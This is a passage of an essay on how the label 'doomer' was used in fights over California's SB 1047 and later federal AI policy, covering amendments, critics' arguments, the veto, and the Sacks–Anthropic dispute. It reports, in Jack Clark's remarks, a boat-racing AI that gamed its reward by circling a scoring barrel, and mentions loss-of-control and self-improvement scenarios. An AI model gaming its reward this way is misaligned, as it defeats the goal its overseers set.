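A coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that a developer has to train a model in order to test it, so requiring the determination before training "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether". The committee's staff replied that the coalition had misread the bill, and that a developer only had to decide *whether* it could make the determination. The staff thought most developers probably couldn't, and that they could then go ahead with training if they used safeguards.

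The staff were right, but a different clause would have given the coalition a better argument. The March version also barred a developer without a positive determination from starting to train a model if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, would use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. This conditional ban on training was far weaker than the six-month halt in the 2023 pause letter, because the developer judged the risk and could meet the condition with better safeguards. It was still the closest the bill came to stopping anyone from building a model, and the final text doesn't contain it.

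| Subject | March 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar expected performance | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million |
| Starting to train | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk remained | Allowed once the safety plan, security and shutdown ability were in place |
| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives, on any computer | Only what the developer controlled |
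| Developer's certificate | Under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior officer, with no perjury clause |
| New state body | A division that reviewed certificates and issued safety standards | A nine-member board that approved another agency's regulations |

The $100 million threshold was in place by June. In August, Wiener dropped the perjury clause and the new division, and replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. This slightly overstates the change, because the final text still allowed court orders, and fines for an imminent threat. Wiener told KQED he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom during a budget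 deficit.

Brian Chau, who writes From the New World, complained that Wiener had eliminated the Frontier Model Division in name only. He was right that a state body remained, though it was weaker. But neither version of the bill required developers to get a license or set a limit that models could not exceed.

### Who used the word, and about what

Chau was among the first to use this vocabulary against the bill. His post *Block SB 1047*, written for From the New World after the Senate passed the bill in May, called the Center for AI Safety a "doomersayer non-profit" and warned of "a regulatory agency of unelected decels". The agency had no staff yet, so "decels" was a prediction about whom it would hire. Much of the post deals with the bill's provisions, such as the perjury clause and liability for altered copies of a model, but Chau also inferred from the center's beliefs about extinction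 that the bill's purpose was to harm AI research.

Chau went further after the August amendments, describing the bill in From the New World as a response to the "baseless, non-empirical concerns of unscientific Doomer billionaires" who believed in human extinction and paid the center's salaries. He was attacking the beliefs of the sponsor's donors. He introduced the passage by quoting Representative Zoe Lofgren's objections to the bill and said he was making explicit what she had "implied far more carefully", though she hadn't mentioned billionaires.

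Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, attacked the beliefs of the bill's supporters without calling them doomers. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported his response to a list of supporting organizations with ties to effective altruism (EA): "EA just doing EA things." Goldman herself used "doomers" to mean pessimists who push for guardrails against an alleged existential risk. She warned that describing the debate as doomers against accelerationists hid serious issues on both sides. Still, under her definition, a person could become a doomer by supporting guardrails without wanting to stop anything.

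Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), led much of the campaign against the bill. In August he discussed it on *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, an episode of a podcast that his colleague Sriram Krishnan hosted with Aarthi Ramamurthy. He began with a fair summary that did not suggest a ban. He said developers of models over the $100 million threshold would report on safety to a state agency and would be liable for a catastrophe if they hadn't followed best practices.

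Ramamurthy then asked who was funding the bill, and Casado answered with the Baptists and bootleggers comparison that Andreessen had used in his June 2023 essay. He traced the fear of AI to *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Casado said he loved. Casado argued that Bostrom had written about an ideal AI and that rich donors later applied the same worries to real systems, which work differently. He placed the bill's backers in a "Doomer line" going back to Bostrom. Later he said that a few well-known people could be relied on to favor "anything that's kind of Doomer", which he immediately explained as "anything regulation."

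Casado used "Doomer" to describe people who want AI regulated, a much larger group than those who want it stopped. He didn't claim that the bill's backers wanted to stop AI. He was also fairly generous to Wiener at first. He had been "a huge fan" of the senator's work on housing and gay rights, and thought Wiener sincerely believed in regulating AI but had no idea why this bill was so bad. By the end of the episode, he was calling Wiener "a rogue politician" and faulting him for stubbornness.

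Krishnan said the episode had shown him how "one sort of minor extremist school of thought" could almost become law once a single powerful person took it up. He also argued, more carefully, that safety plans sound harmless, but in a year or two somebody could compare them, notice that open-source developers had done less work, and declare their models unsafe. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) defended the bill as a light-touch "first step" and "a bare minimum", which wouldn't have reassured Krishnan. Krishnan's worry is reasonable, but it's about what later officials might do with the law and doesn't depend on any theory of what Wiener wanted.

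Other opponents mocked the fear of catastrophe in different words. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, wrote in the spring that the bill made developers engage in "speculative fiction" about machines running amok. *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, a post on LessWrong, reported that The Economist had dismissed belief in catastrophic harm as "quasi-religious". The prominent researchers who opposed the bill mostly argued about its effects, sometimes in dire terms. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that without open-source AI, startups would "just die", which seemed "pretty apocalyptic" to him.

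At least one supporter of the bill cheerfully applied the label to himself. After the veto, Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that the fight had proved "AI doomers are willing to stand up to Big Tech".

Of these critics, only Chau both used the label and claimed that the bill was meant to damage AI research. The others who used it attacked the backers' beliefs or their money. Softening the bill clearly didn't make its critics' language milder, since Chau's "Doomer billionaires" and Casado's "Doomer line" both date from August, after Wiener had made the changes. The approaching Assembly vote probably explains the timing.

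### Critics who argued from the text

Most of the organized opposition did not use the word "doomer". Local News Matters reported that Meta told lawmakers the bill would deter innovation, and that Google said it would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. It also reported that more than 130 startup founders, writing with Y Combinator, feared the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". In August, a16z sent Wiener a letter that was much more polite than its partners' comments on a podcast. The letter said the firm was confident he intended to protect Californians, "a laudable goal", but argued that the bill would fail to do so.

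Anjney Midha, one of those partners, spent most of an interview, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), on thresholds and liability, but he also called the safety concerns "largely science fiction". He predicted that better algorithms would soon let far cheaper models match the ones the bill covered, and asked whether the $100 million threshold included failed runs, data or salaries. The bill's final text partly answers this by counting only the cost of computing.

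The best argument against the threshold was that cost is a poor guide to danger. Casado said someone could spend a million dollars training a narrow model on secret information and get something very dangerous, while a $100 million general model might be harmless. According to the committee's analysis, Wiener replied that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it. Nobody had yet trained a model above the threshold, so only testing could rule out dangerous capabilities there. Both claims can be true. The threshold would miss some dangerous models and require testing for some safe ones.

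Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, objected to regulating models at all. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he argued that lawmakers should regulate what people do with AI, and said he would welcome a law against nonconsensual deepfake pornography. He told KQED that the bill dealt with "hypothetical risks". Regulating use works well for harms like deepfakes but less well for the bill's main subject, because a terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen is already breaking the law and is unlikely to comply with further rules.

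Some of these critics used the word "ban". GZERO Media reported that Y Combinator, in its June letter, called the shutdown requirement a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". Steven Tiell of the Atlantic Council considered the bill a good start but worried that the requirement assumed developers could control altered copies of their models. On 1 July, Wiener (2024) told Y Combinator and a16z that the bill would not amount to a ban on open-source releases.

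By August, Senator Scott Wiener had the stronger argument about shutdown, but the bill still required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes involving altered copies of their models. A company that can't stop strangers from removing the safeguards might decide not to publish its model. The phrase "de facto ban" exaggerates this problem, but the problem is real and comes from the bill's wording, regardless of what its sponsors believed about extinction.

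Lofgren's criticism was mostly of this kind. In a letter to Wiener, she wrote that AI safety science was still at an early stage, that the standards the bill relied on did not yet exist, and that companies would leave the state. But she also wrote that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and neglected misinformation, discrimination and lost jobs. The bill's definition of critical harm doesn't mention extinction, so she seems to have taken the word "existential" from the wider debate.

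Dean Ball focused much more on the sponsors' ideology. He opened his 21 August Pirate Wires article with the liability rules and predicted the "gradual death of frontier open-source AI". He then asked why Wiener kept defending the bill against so much opposition, and devoted most of the rest of the article to the people around Wiener. Ball wrote that doomers led almost all the groups working on AI policy when ChatGPT appeared, that they lived in a "doomer echo chamber", and that the Center for AI Safety and its director, Dan Hendrycks, had drafted SB 1047 "in all but name".

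Ball also wrote that earlier that year the center had proposed stringent rules for models above 10²³ operations, which he described as a de facto ban on open-source models larger than GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. If he described the proposal correctly, it is good evidence that the co-sponsor wanted far more than SB 1047 contained. But he didn't compare the proposal's threshold with the bill's, which was a thousand times higher, so a reader could easily think that Wiener's bill did something similar.

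Ball then concluded that Wiener's stance on AI was "the same as EA's", because the senator had worked for years with housing groups funded by Open Philanthropy, the funder associated with effective altruism. That work could explain how Wiener met people in effective altruism, but it is weak evidence of what he thought about AI. Elsewhere in the article, Ball treats "Wiener and the doomers" as two separate parties. Ball's objection to the liability rules doesn't depend on this argument about Wiener.

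After the veto, Ball was friendlier to the safety movement. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he warned it against allying with people who dislike technology in general. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quoted, he described the movement as "pro-science, techno-optimist, anti-stagnation" and said it could become the "anti-AI" movement its opponents often accused it of being.

### Wiener's reply

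Wiener (2024) replied to Lofgren on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that certain opponents "regularly dismiss bill supporters as 'doomers'" who worry about far-fetched threats out of *Terminator*. Whatever one thinks of such threats, he wrote, "those risks are not the focus of this legislation". He said the bill dealt with tangible dangers, such as AI that helps people create new pathogens or shut down the electric grid and the banking system. OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons as a potential danger of their own models.

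He also addressed the suspicion that the bill would stop development. The bill didn't require companies to get a license or any other official approval before building or releasing a model, he wrote, although Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended licensing to Congress the year before.

Wiener's description of the bill is mostly accurate. The definition of critical harm lists weapons and cyberattacks first, and $500 million in damage is far short of extinction. But he was right to write "focus", because the bill also covered a small version of the *Terminator* scenario, the loss of control that some people fear from AI. The third kind of critical harm involves a model that acts with little human oversight and does something criminal. The safety incidents that a developer had to report include a model doing things no user had requested.

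The letter answers the charge about the bill's backers less convincingly. In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill, which usually means they help develop it and lobby for it. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, names three sponsors: Encode Justice, a youth group; Economic Security Action California; and the Action Fund through which the Center for AI Safety lobbies. The Center for AI Safety had organized the extinction statement a year earlier. Casado told listeners they could find the center's views on existential risk on its website, and he was right that it didn't hide them.

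An opponent who called SB 1047 a doomer bill could have cited the legislature's own analysis and a supporter's description to connect it to fears of existential risk. The Judiciary Committee's staff wrote that regulation was especially urgent because of "the existential risks that many believe unfettered AI advancement poses", and quoted both the pause letter and the extinction statement. When Chamber of Progress called the threats imaginary, the staff quoted the extinction statement again in reply. Astral Codex Ten, one of the bill's warmest supporters, described it as a bill to make companies reduce the risk of "existential catastrophes".

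Wiener, Teri Olle of Economic Security California and Sneha Revanur of Encode Justice, who all backed the bill, told Lovely that they were far more focused on catastrophes well short of extinction. None of the three worked for the Center for AI Safety, but its lobbyist, Nathan Calvin, said much the same to KQED. Astral Codex Ten described Olle's organization as a generic progressive nonprofit that wanted AI's benefits shared widely, and credited it with the idea for the bill's public computing cluster. The group is therefore unlikely to have secretly wanted a ban.

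It's also unclear how much of the bill the center wrote. Ball said it wrote nearly all of it. Alexander, who talked to supporters, thought the three sponsors had supplied many of the specifics and guessed that the center had contributed technical expertise. He also knew of an earlier influence, an ex-girlfriend of his who had explained AI risk to Wiener.

In his letter, Wiener therefore answers the claim that SB 1047 was about extinction, but not the claim that fear of extinction was one of the reasons the bill existed. The second claim was true, and he might have done better to admit it. He could have added that the motive didn't change what the bill required, since a developer would have run the same tests for bioweapons whether the bill's sponsor feared a pandemic or human extinction.

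### The votes and the veto

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August, but sources disagree about the count. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'* reported 41–16, and Senator Scott Wiener's office reported 49–15. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives 48–16, and FastDemocracy also lists 48 votes in favor. The Senate approved the amendments the next day, by 30–9 according to the wiki or 29–9 according to Astral Codex Ten. The counts probably differ because some members voted late or changed their votes.

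The bill passed easily, so the talk of doomers hadn't turned most legislators against it. But votes against it in the Senate rose from one to nine even as the bill became milder. The campaign against it presumably contributed. By then Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and OpenAI had also opposed it, so the increase can't be attributed to any one argument.

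Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) gave several reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security.
- It took no account of whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.
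- It did not rest on an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were actually developing, and any rules had to keep pace with the technology.
- It might curtail innovation that benefits the public.

In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom called the bill well-intentioned and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also disagreed with people who thought there was no problem to solve. He didn't use the word "doomer," suggest that Wiener wanted to stop AI, or mention extinction, the sponsors or effective altruism.

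Newsom's remarks about evidence come closest to echoing the label. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and praised federal work on "demonstrable risks" and his own bills on "specific, known risks". He is much more likely to have taken this complaint from Lofgren and Ng, who had made it without insulting anyone, than from Chau, who a few weeks earlier had called the donors' concerns "non-empirical" and "unscientific". Newsom's second reason, about how people use a system, is close to Ng's main argument. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng approvingly quoted Newsom's lines about evidence and thanked Casado and LeCun, among others, for helping to defeat the bill.

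In a response published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called any implication that the bill lacked empirical evidence "patently absurd". He also complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Newsom's two criticisms are compatible, since a rule can cover the wrong models and burden them too heavily. But they point toward different replacements, and Newsom didn't say which he wanted.

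Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, didn't believe Newsom's stated reasons at all, and claimed that nobody held the view about small models. He was wrong about that, because the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had argued in the spring that small models could be more dangerous than large ones, and Casado made the same argument in August. Alexander thought Newsom owed favors to rich opponents of the bill, especially Ron Conway, an investor who had helped Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. Alexander's sources were anonymous people on the losing side, which is a reason for caution. But if they were right, Newsom's decision had little to do with what anyone called the bill's supporters.

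## Federal officials take up the argument and then the word, July 2024 to October 2025

In July 2024, two months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas spoke against a set of federal AI bills that would have required much less of developers than SB 1047. He made most of the same arguments that Andreessen had made in June 2023, including the one about companies that profit from fear, but he didn't call anyone a doomer. Vice President JD Vance made a shorter version of the case in Paris in February 2025, also without using the word. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, used it in August 2025, when he announced that the doomers had been wrong.

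### The Senate Commerce Committee, July 2024

Cruz was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, which met on 31 July 2024 to vote on a long list of bills. Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) counts ten that dealt with AI. The committee approved all but one of these by voice vote, according to its *Executive Session* (2024). The exception, a bill to give more researchers the means to experiment with AI, passed 19–7.

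Cruz directed most of his anger at the Future of AI Innovation Act. It would have written into law the AI Safety Institute, a small federal office that President Biden had created by executive order to test advanced models and develop guidelines. MeriTalk reported that the bill's main sponsors, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Todd Young, stressed that its standards would be voluntary.

The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act came closest to being a safety bill. Senator Amy Klobuchar wrote it with the Republican John Thune and had described it at a hearing earlier that month (transcribed by Tech Policy Press). The Commerce Department would set minimum testing standards for the riskiest systems, such as those that manage the electric grid, and companies using AI would have to send the department regular risk assessments. Thune presented the bill as a way to protect consumers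 and "limit government intervention" (Office of Sen. John Thune, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee*, 2024). Most of the other bills paid for research, training or public education. Cruz himself had co-written a bill against fake explicit images of real people.

None of these bills would have required developers to get a license or stop training models. Cruz nevertheless described them as the first steps toward European-style control of the industry. His prepared remarks, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, blamed regulatory capture, which he called "a tale as old as time". He said wealthy AI entrepreneurs hype their inventions as uniquely powerful and dangerous, although the existential dangers are "all theoretical". Their companies, he argued, ask the government to save them from themselves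 and place former employees in the executive branch and Congress to write the rules. He said the companies then applaud the new bureaucracy, which protects them from competitors while innovation moves to China.

He had some evidence, since OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had all endorsed the Future of AI Innovation Act that week, as Transformer reported. But a startup can ignore a voluntary guideline, so it's hard to see how this bill would have kept one out of the market. Cruz probably thought that voluntary standards eventually become mandatory. At a hearing in May 2025 he called standards a "code word for regulation", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Krishnan had a similar worry about SB 1047. The worry is reasonable, but it would count equally against almost any attempt to measure whether AI is safe.

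The Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for AI safety laws, also welcomed four of the bills in *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024). Someone who believed Andreessen's story about Baptists and bootleggers could point to this agreement between the worriers and the big companies, but they might also have agreed because the bills were so mild.

Cruz was right that AI had not yet caused a catastrophe, but that is a weak argument against testing, since tests are meant to find dangers before anyone is hurt. He also didn't apply the standard evenly. He mentioned cybersecurity weaknesses as a risk that Congress might guard against now, and attacks on critical infrastructure are one of the catastrophes SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

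Extinction was a small part of Cruz's complaint. He put "the entire annihilation of the human race" at the end of a list of supposed dangers that began with disinformation, bias and climate change. One amendment he won that day was about race and sex in federal AI guidance. Andreessen had grouped the same worries together when he called people concerned about hate speech a kind of doomer, but Cruz used no label for the people who held them.

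He accused the bills' supporters of greed and of wanting bigger government, but not of wanting AI stopped. He had come closer to that accusation in an earlier statement for a hearing on transparency in AI, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *AI Has Opportunity to Improve Lives, Spur Economic Growth*. He complained of "Terminator-style fearmongering" and said that colleagues had embraced "doomsday AI scenarios" to justify regulation. The proposals he listed were licensing, a new agency and mandatory impact assessments. He then said, "Instead of riling fears and pausing AI development, let's pause before we regulate." None of the proposals he had listed was a pause. Licensing is strict enough that calling it one is understandable, but an impact assessment isn't, and a listener would have thought that senators were proposing to halt AI.

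### Vance, from the committee to Paris

Vance made his version of the capture argument on 11 July 2024, while he was still a senator from Ohio, at the hearing where Klobuchar described her bill (Senate Commerce Committee, *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant*, 2024). He granted that AI raised real safety issues, such as chatbots that help predators reach children, but he worried that such concerns were being used to justify rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents". He said that chief executives of large companies often came to Congress to talk about the terrible dangers of AI, and that a law passed under that pressure would probably suit them better than it suited consumers. Axios (2024) reported the remark the same day and noted that he was a leading contender to be Trump's running mate.

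Other Republicans made similar arguments. Senator Eric Schmitt of Missouri said at the hearing that the Biden administration and big technology companies were in an "unholy alliance" to crowd out competitors. He added that mail fraud is illegal whether the fraudster writes with AI or a pen, which is Andrew Ng's argument for regulating the uses of AI rather than the models themselves.

Amba Kak, a witness from the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the big AI companies, said some of them were telling policymakers to ignore how they train their models and look only at what the models produce. She thought they were plainly serving their own interests. So the incumbents were lobbying against some rules while supposedly asking for others.

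Vance took the argument abroad on 11 February 2025, in a speech of about fifteen minutes to the AI Action Summit in Paris. He didn't use the word "doomer", according to the full transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He opened by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the title of the conference a couple of years before. In the line that reporters remembered, he said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He said the winners would be countries that built power plants and chip factories.

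He told his audience to ask who was demanding the most regulation, and said it was very often people who already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, he said, a government should ask whether they would benefit the public or the incumbent. He was mostly attacking European law on privacy and online content, which he said cost small firms too much. Near the end he added that this didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters".

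Vance also said that restricting AI's development now would mean "paralyzing" it. He didn't distinguish between the restrictions this could cover, such as a ban, a license or a paperwork requirement. He wasn't talking about any particular bill or its author, and he never suggested that advocates of safety rules wanted to end AI. If anything, he implied the reverse, since a company that wants to keep its lead in a market doesn't want the market to disappear.

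His question about who benefits is a good one, but he should have asked it about deregulation too. On 8 May 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft testified before the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz by then chaired, and urged a hands-off approach. *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Lima-Strong, 2025) called this a notable shift in posture for some of the witnesses. Two years earlier, Altman had recommended licensing to Congress. If an incumbent's support for a rule is a reason to distrust it, an incumbent's opposition should count in its favor, but no Republican on the committee seems to have drawn that conclusion.

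Cruz still wasn't using "doomer" in his prepared remarks in September 2025, when he introduced a bill that would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations. The remarks, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI Policy Should Harness the Power of American Ingenuity*, do use "existential," but to describe the race with China. Senators speak more loosely when they question witnesses than when they read from a text, so members of Congress may well have said "doomer" aloud by then, and the prepared speeches show only that the argument didn't depend on the word.

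### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, according to Fortune (2026). While in that role, he kept co-hosting the podcast All-In, which spent part of one episode on "The AI Doomer Ecosystem". He used the podcast's vocabulary in his work as a White House official.

David Sacks' best-known use of the word came in a post on X on 9 August 2025, which began, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) put the post's length at about 600 words. The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted it in full, approvingly, as *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

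According to Sacks, doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off". The leading AI model would become clever enough to improve itself, the improved version would be better still at improving itself, and it would soon leave every competitor behind and become a "godlike superintelligence". He gave three reasons for thinking that this had failed:

- The leading models were getting similar scores on benchmarks.
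- Companies kept overtaking one another with new versions, which shouldn't happen if one of them has taken off.
- Models were specializing in areas such as coding or mathematics, and no single model was becoming best at everything.

He called the situation "Goldilocks". Five American companies were competing at the frontier. Open-source models offered most of the capability at a fraction of the cost, and startups could build products on top. People still had to tell the models what to do and check what came back, so he thought predictions of mass job losses were overhyped too. The dystopia he worried about most was a dominant company working with the government to censor people, and competition made that harder.

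Sacks hedged more than his first sentence suggests. He wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that continued competition was not guaranteed.

Sacks didn't name anyone who had made the failed prediction, but some people did hold that view. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that Casado blamed for the "Doomer line", discusses at length how the first project to build a self-improving AI might gain a decisive lead. Yudkowsky argued for years that such an AI could pass human abilities very quickly. Other people who feared a catastrophe disagreed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that progress would probably be more gradual, with the economy changing visibly before anyone had a superintelligence. His view fits Sacks's observations well, and he still feared a catastrophe.

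Even against Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the evidence was weaker than Sacks suggested. Their forecast is about what happens once AI can do most of the work of AI research. The models of August 2025 couldn't do that, so a close race among them was to be expected whether the forecast is true or false. The close race does count against anyone who thought a single company would pull far ahead before AI reached that point.

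By December 2026 his description of the market had held up well, since no company had pulled far ahead, at least among released models.

Sacks's claims about the models' limits have held up much worse. He said they needed heavy prompting and repeated checking to be very useful, but AI now does a real share of the work of building AI, which is where the takeoff story starts. The race has stayed close anyway, which is better evidence for Sacks than anything he had in 2025. But the feedback he dismissed has begun, and it's too early to say how strong it will get.

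(His claim about jobs ran into trouble within two days. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, cited a survey in which layoffs jumped 140 percent in July, nearly half of them linked to AI and "technological updates". One month of layoffs and a category that broad don't prove much either way.)

For the people who wrote safety bills, though, it hardly matters whether Sacks was right about takeoff. SB 1047 was about models that could help someone build a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. A model can do that without improving itself or outperforming its competitors. If five companies had equally capable models, a terrorist could try all five, as well as any he could download. Competition might also tempt each company to cut its testing short. So if Sacks described the market accurately, a rule that applies to every large developer may be more useful.

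The post weakens one argument for a ban, the argument that whoever first builds a self-improving AI will take control of everything before others can react. Sacks didn't mention testing, reporting or liability in it, so he didn't accuse any bill's author of seeking a ban or give a reason to reject the bills. But a reader who already thought of safety bills as doomer policy could easily take the post as a reason to reject them, because Sacks, a White House official, had just announced that the doomers were wrong.

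Sacks later described the choice as one between progress and stopping. In May 2026, after leaving the job, he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". Some people did want to stop AI progress by then, but most of the legislation he had opposed in office would not have stopped it.

### Sacks and Anthropic, October 2025

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave Sacks a better target on 13 October 2025, when he published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but people who turn on the light now, Clark said, find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

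Clark gave several reasons. Anthropic's newest model, Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs than earlier models of being aware that it was an AI. Clark said his argument didn't depend on whether the awareness was real, because the behavior was hard to explain or predict either way. He recalled an experiment from 2016, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI. They had trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It never finished the race. It drove in circles through the same high-score barrel, repeatedly setting the boat on fire. Clark thought that modern chatbots, which companies train to get high marks for being helpful, had the same basic problem. He also pointed out that AI had begun to write parts of the software used to build its successors, though he stressed that this wasn't yet self-improving AI.

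Clark sounds frightened in this speech, and it's fair to call it alarming, but he asked only for reporting rules, the mildest kind of regulation anyone was discussing. He wanted the public to make AI companies release data on jobs and on their products' effects on mental health. He wanted people worried about AI that pursues the wrong goals to "force us to publish details on this". He also called himself a technology optimist and said that the leading labs would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing the next year.

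A suspicious reader could still point to Clark's remarks about crises. He said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", though he didn't say how ambitious. He also said that some crisis would surely come and that people should have policy ideas ready for it.

Sacks replied on X the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quoted him as saying that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

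Neither quotation uses the word "doomer," and the charge makes sense without it. It is Cruz's argument from the July 2024 markup, applied to one company. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that people who warn about AI want to ban it. If Sacks was right about Anthropic, the company was one of Andreessen's bootleggers and did not want a ban.

Clark replied to Sacks in a post that Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* quotes. He said that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and on the importance of a federal standard, and that the company would love to work with the administration. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied at greater length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported that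 Sacks's post had prompted the statement.

Amodei's main evidence was SB 53, the California law requiring published safety plans, which Anthropic had supported. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption to protect startups. He said startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so hurting them would make no sense. He also said Anthropic preferred one national standard, but AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Anthropic had therefore opposed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted down 99–1.

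The exemption is a strong reply, because the startups that Anthropic was supposedly trying to crush don't have to follow the law. The law could still favor Anthropic over its large rivals, OpenAI, Google and Meta, if Anthropic had already been doing more of what the law requires than they had, but those companies aren't startups.

Blaming Anthropic for the "state regulatory frenzy" was weaker still. Three nonprofits had sponsored SB 1047. Gizmodo found little evidence that the company was single-handedly behind the states' laws, and pointed out that OpenAI had said it was "pleased" with SB 53 and that Meta had called it a step in the right direction. Anthropic did spend $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter. It was also the only major lab to back SB 53 before it passed, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic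 in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025). Anthropic therefore helped with one important state law, but calling it "principally responsible" for the frenzy exaggerates that help into a national campaign.

A person accused of "fear-mongering" can believe a warning and also gain from it. Clark and Amodei had worried about such risks since the boat-racing experiment in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, so Clark probably meant what he said, though he could still be wrong.

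The quarrel was also about ordinary politics. Nolan noted that Amodei had likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" and had criticized the administration for letting advanced chips go to China. Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic and said the company had deliberately presented itself as a foe of the administration. Amodei's reply was conciliatory. He mentioned a $200 million defense contract, praised Trump's AI plan, and quoted Vance's recent remark that AI would probably both help and hurt people and that the aim should be to maximize the good and minimize the bad. That remark was milder than anything Vance said in Paris, and most people who write safety bills would agree with it.

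Sriram Krishnan, who had hosted Casado's podcast interview about SB 1047 and was now a senior White House adviser on AI, joined in on Sacks's side. Nolan reported that Krishnan complained of an "AI safety industrial complex" and suspected its members of using their influence in California to "sneak in" rules that would bind every other state too. He had a point about California, because a law that binds the companies based there affects the AI that everyone else uses. But "sneak" is a poor description of how the bill passed, since it went through public hearings and a governor signed it.

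Krishnan described a network of groups, whereas Sacks had accused one company. Sacks took up Krishnan's idea in November and renamed it the "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025).

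## The argument that safety bills and ban campaigns are one movement

If the people who lobby for safety bills and the people who campaign for a ban belong to one movement with one goal, then treating a bill's author as a ban advocate is fair, or close to fair. Krishnan hinted at this when he complained of an "AI safety industrial complex". Other critics have supplied evidence in pieces since 2023, and the best case they have runs as follows:

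1. A few donors pay both for groups that lobby for safety bills and for groups that want AI development stopped.
2. People move between those groups and share a belief that AI may cause human extinction.
3. Some groups that support modest bills have said they want far more than the bills contain.
4. So a modest bill is a first step toward a halt, and legislators should judge it as one.

The argument doesn't require a secret plot, because lobbyists normally settle for less when they can't get what they want. Someone who wants a halt to AI development but can't get one might support a reporting law in the meantime. Opponents of smoking supported warning labels on cigarettes long before any government banned smoking in bars.

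### Weiss-Blatt's map of the money

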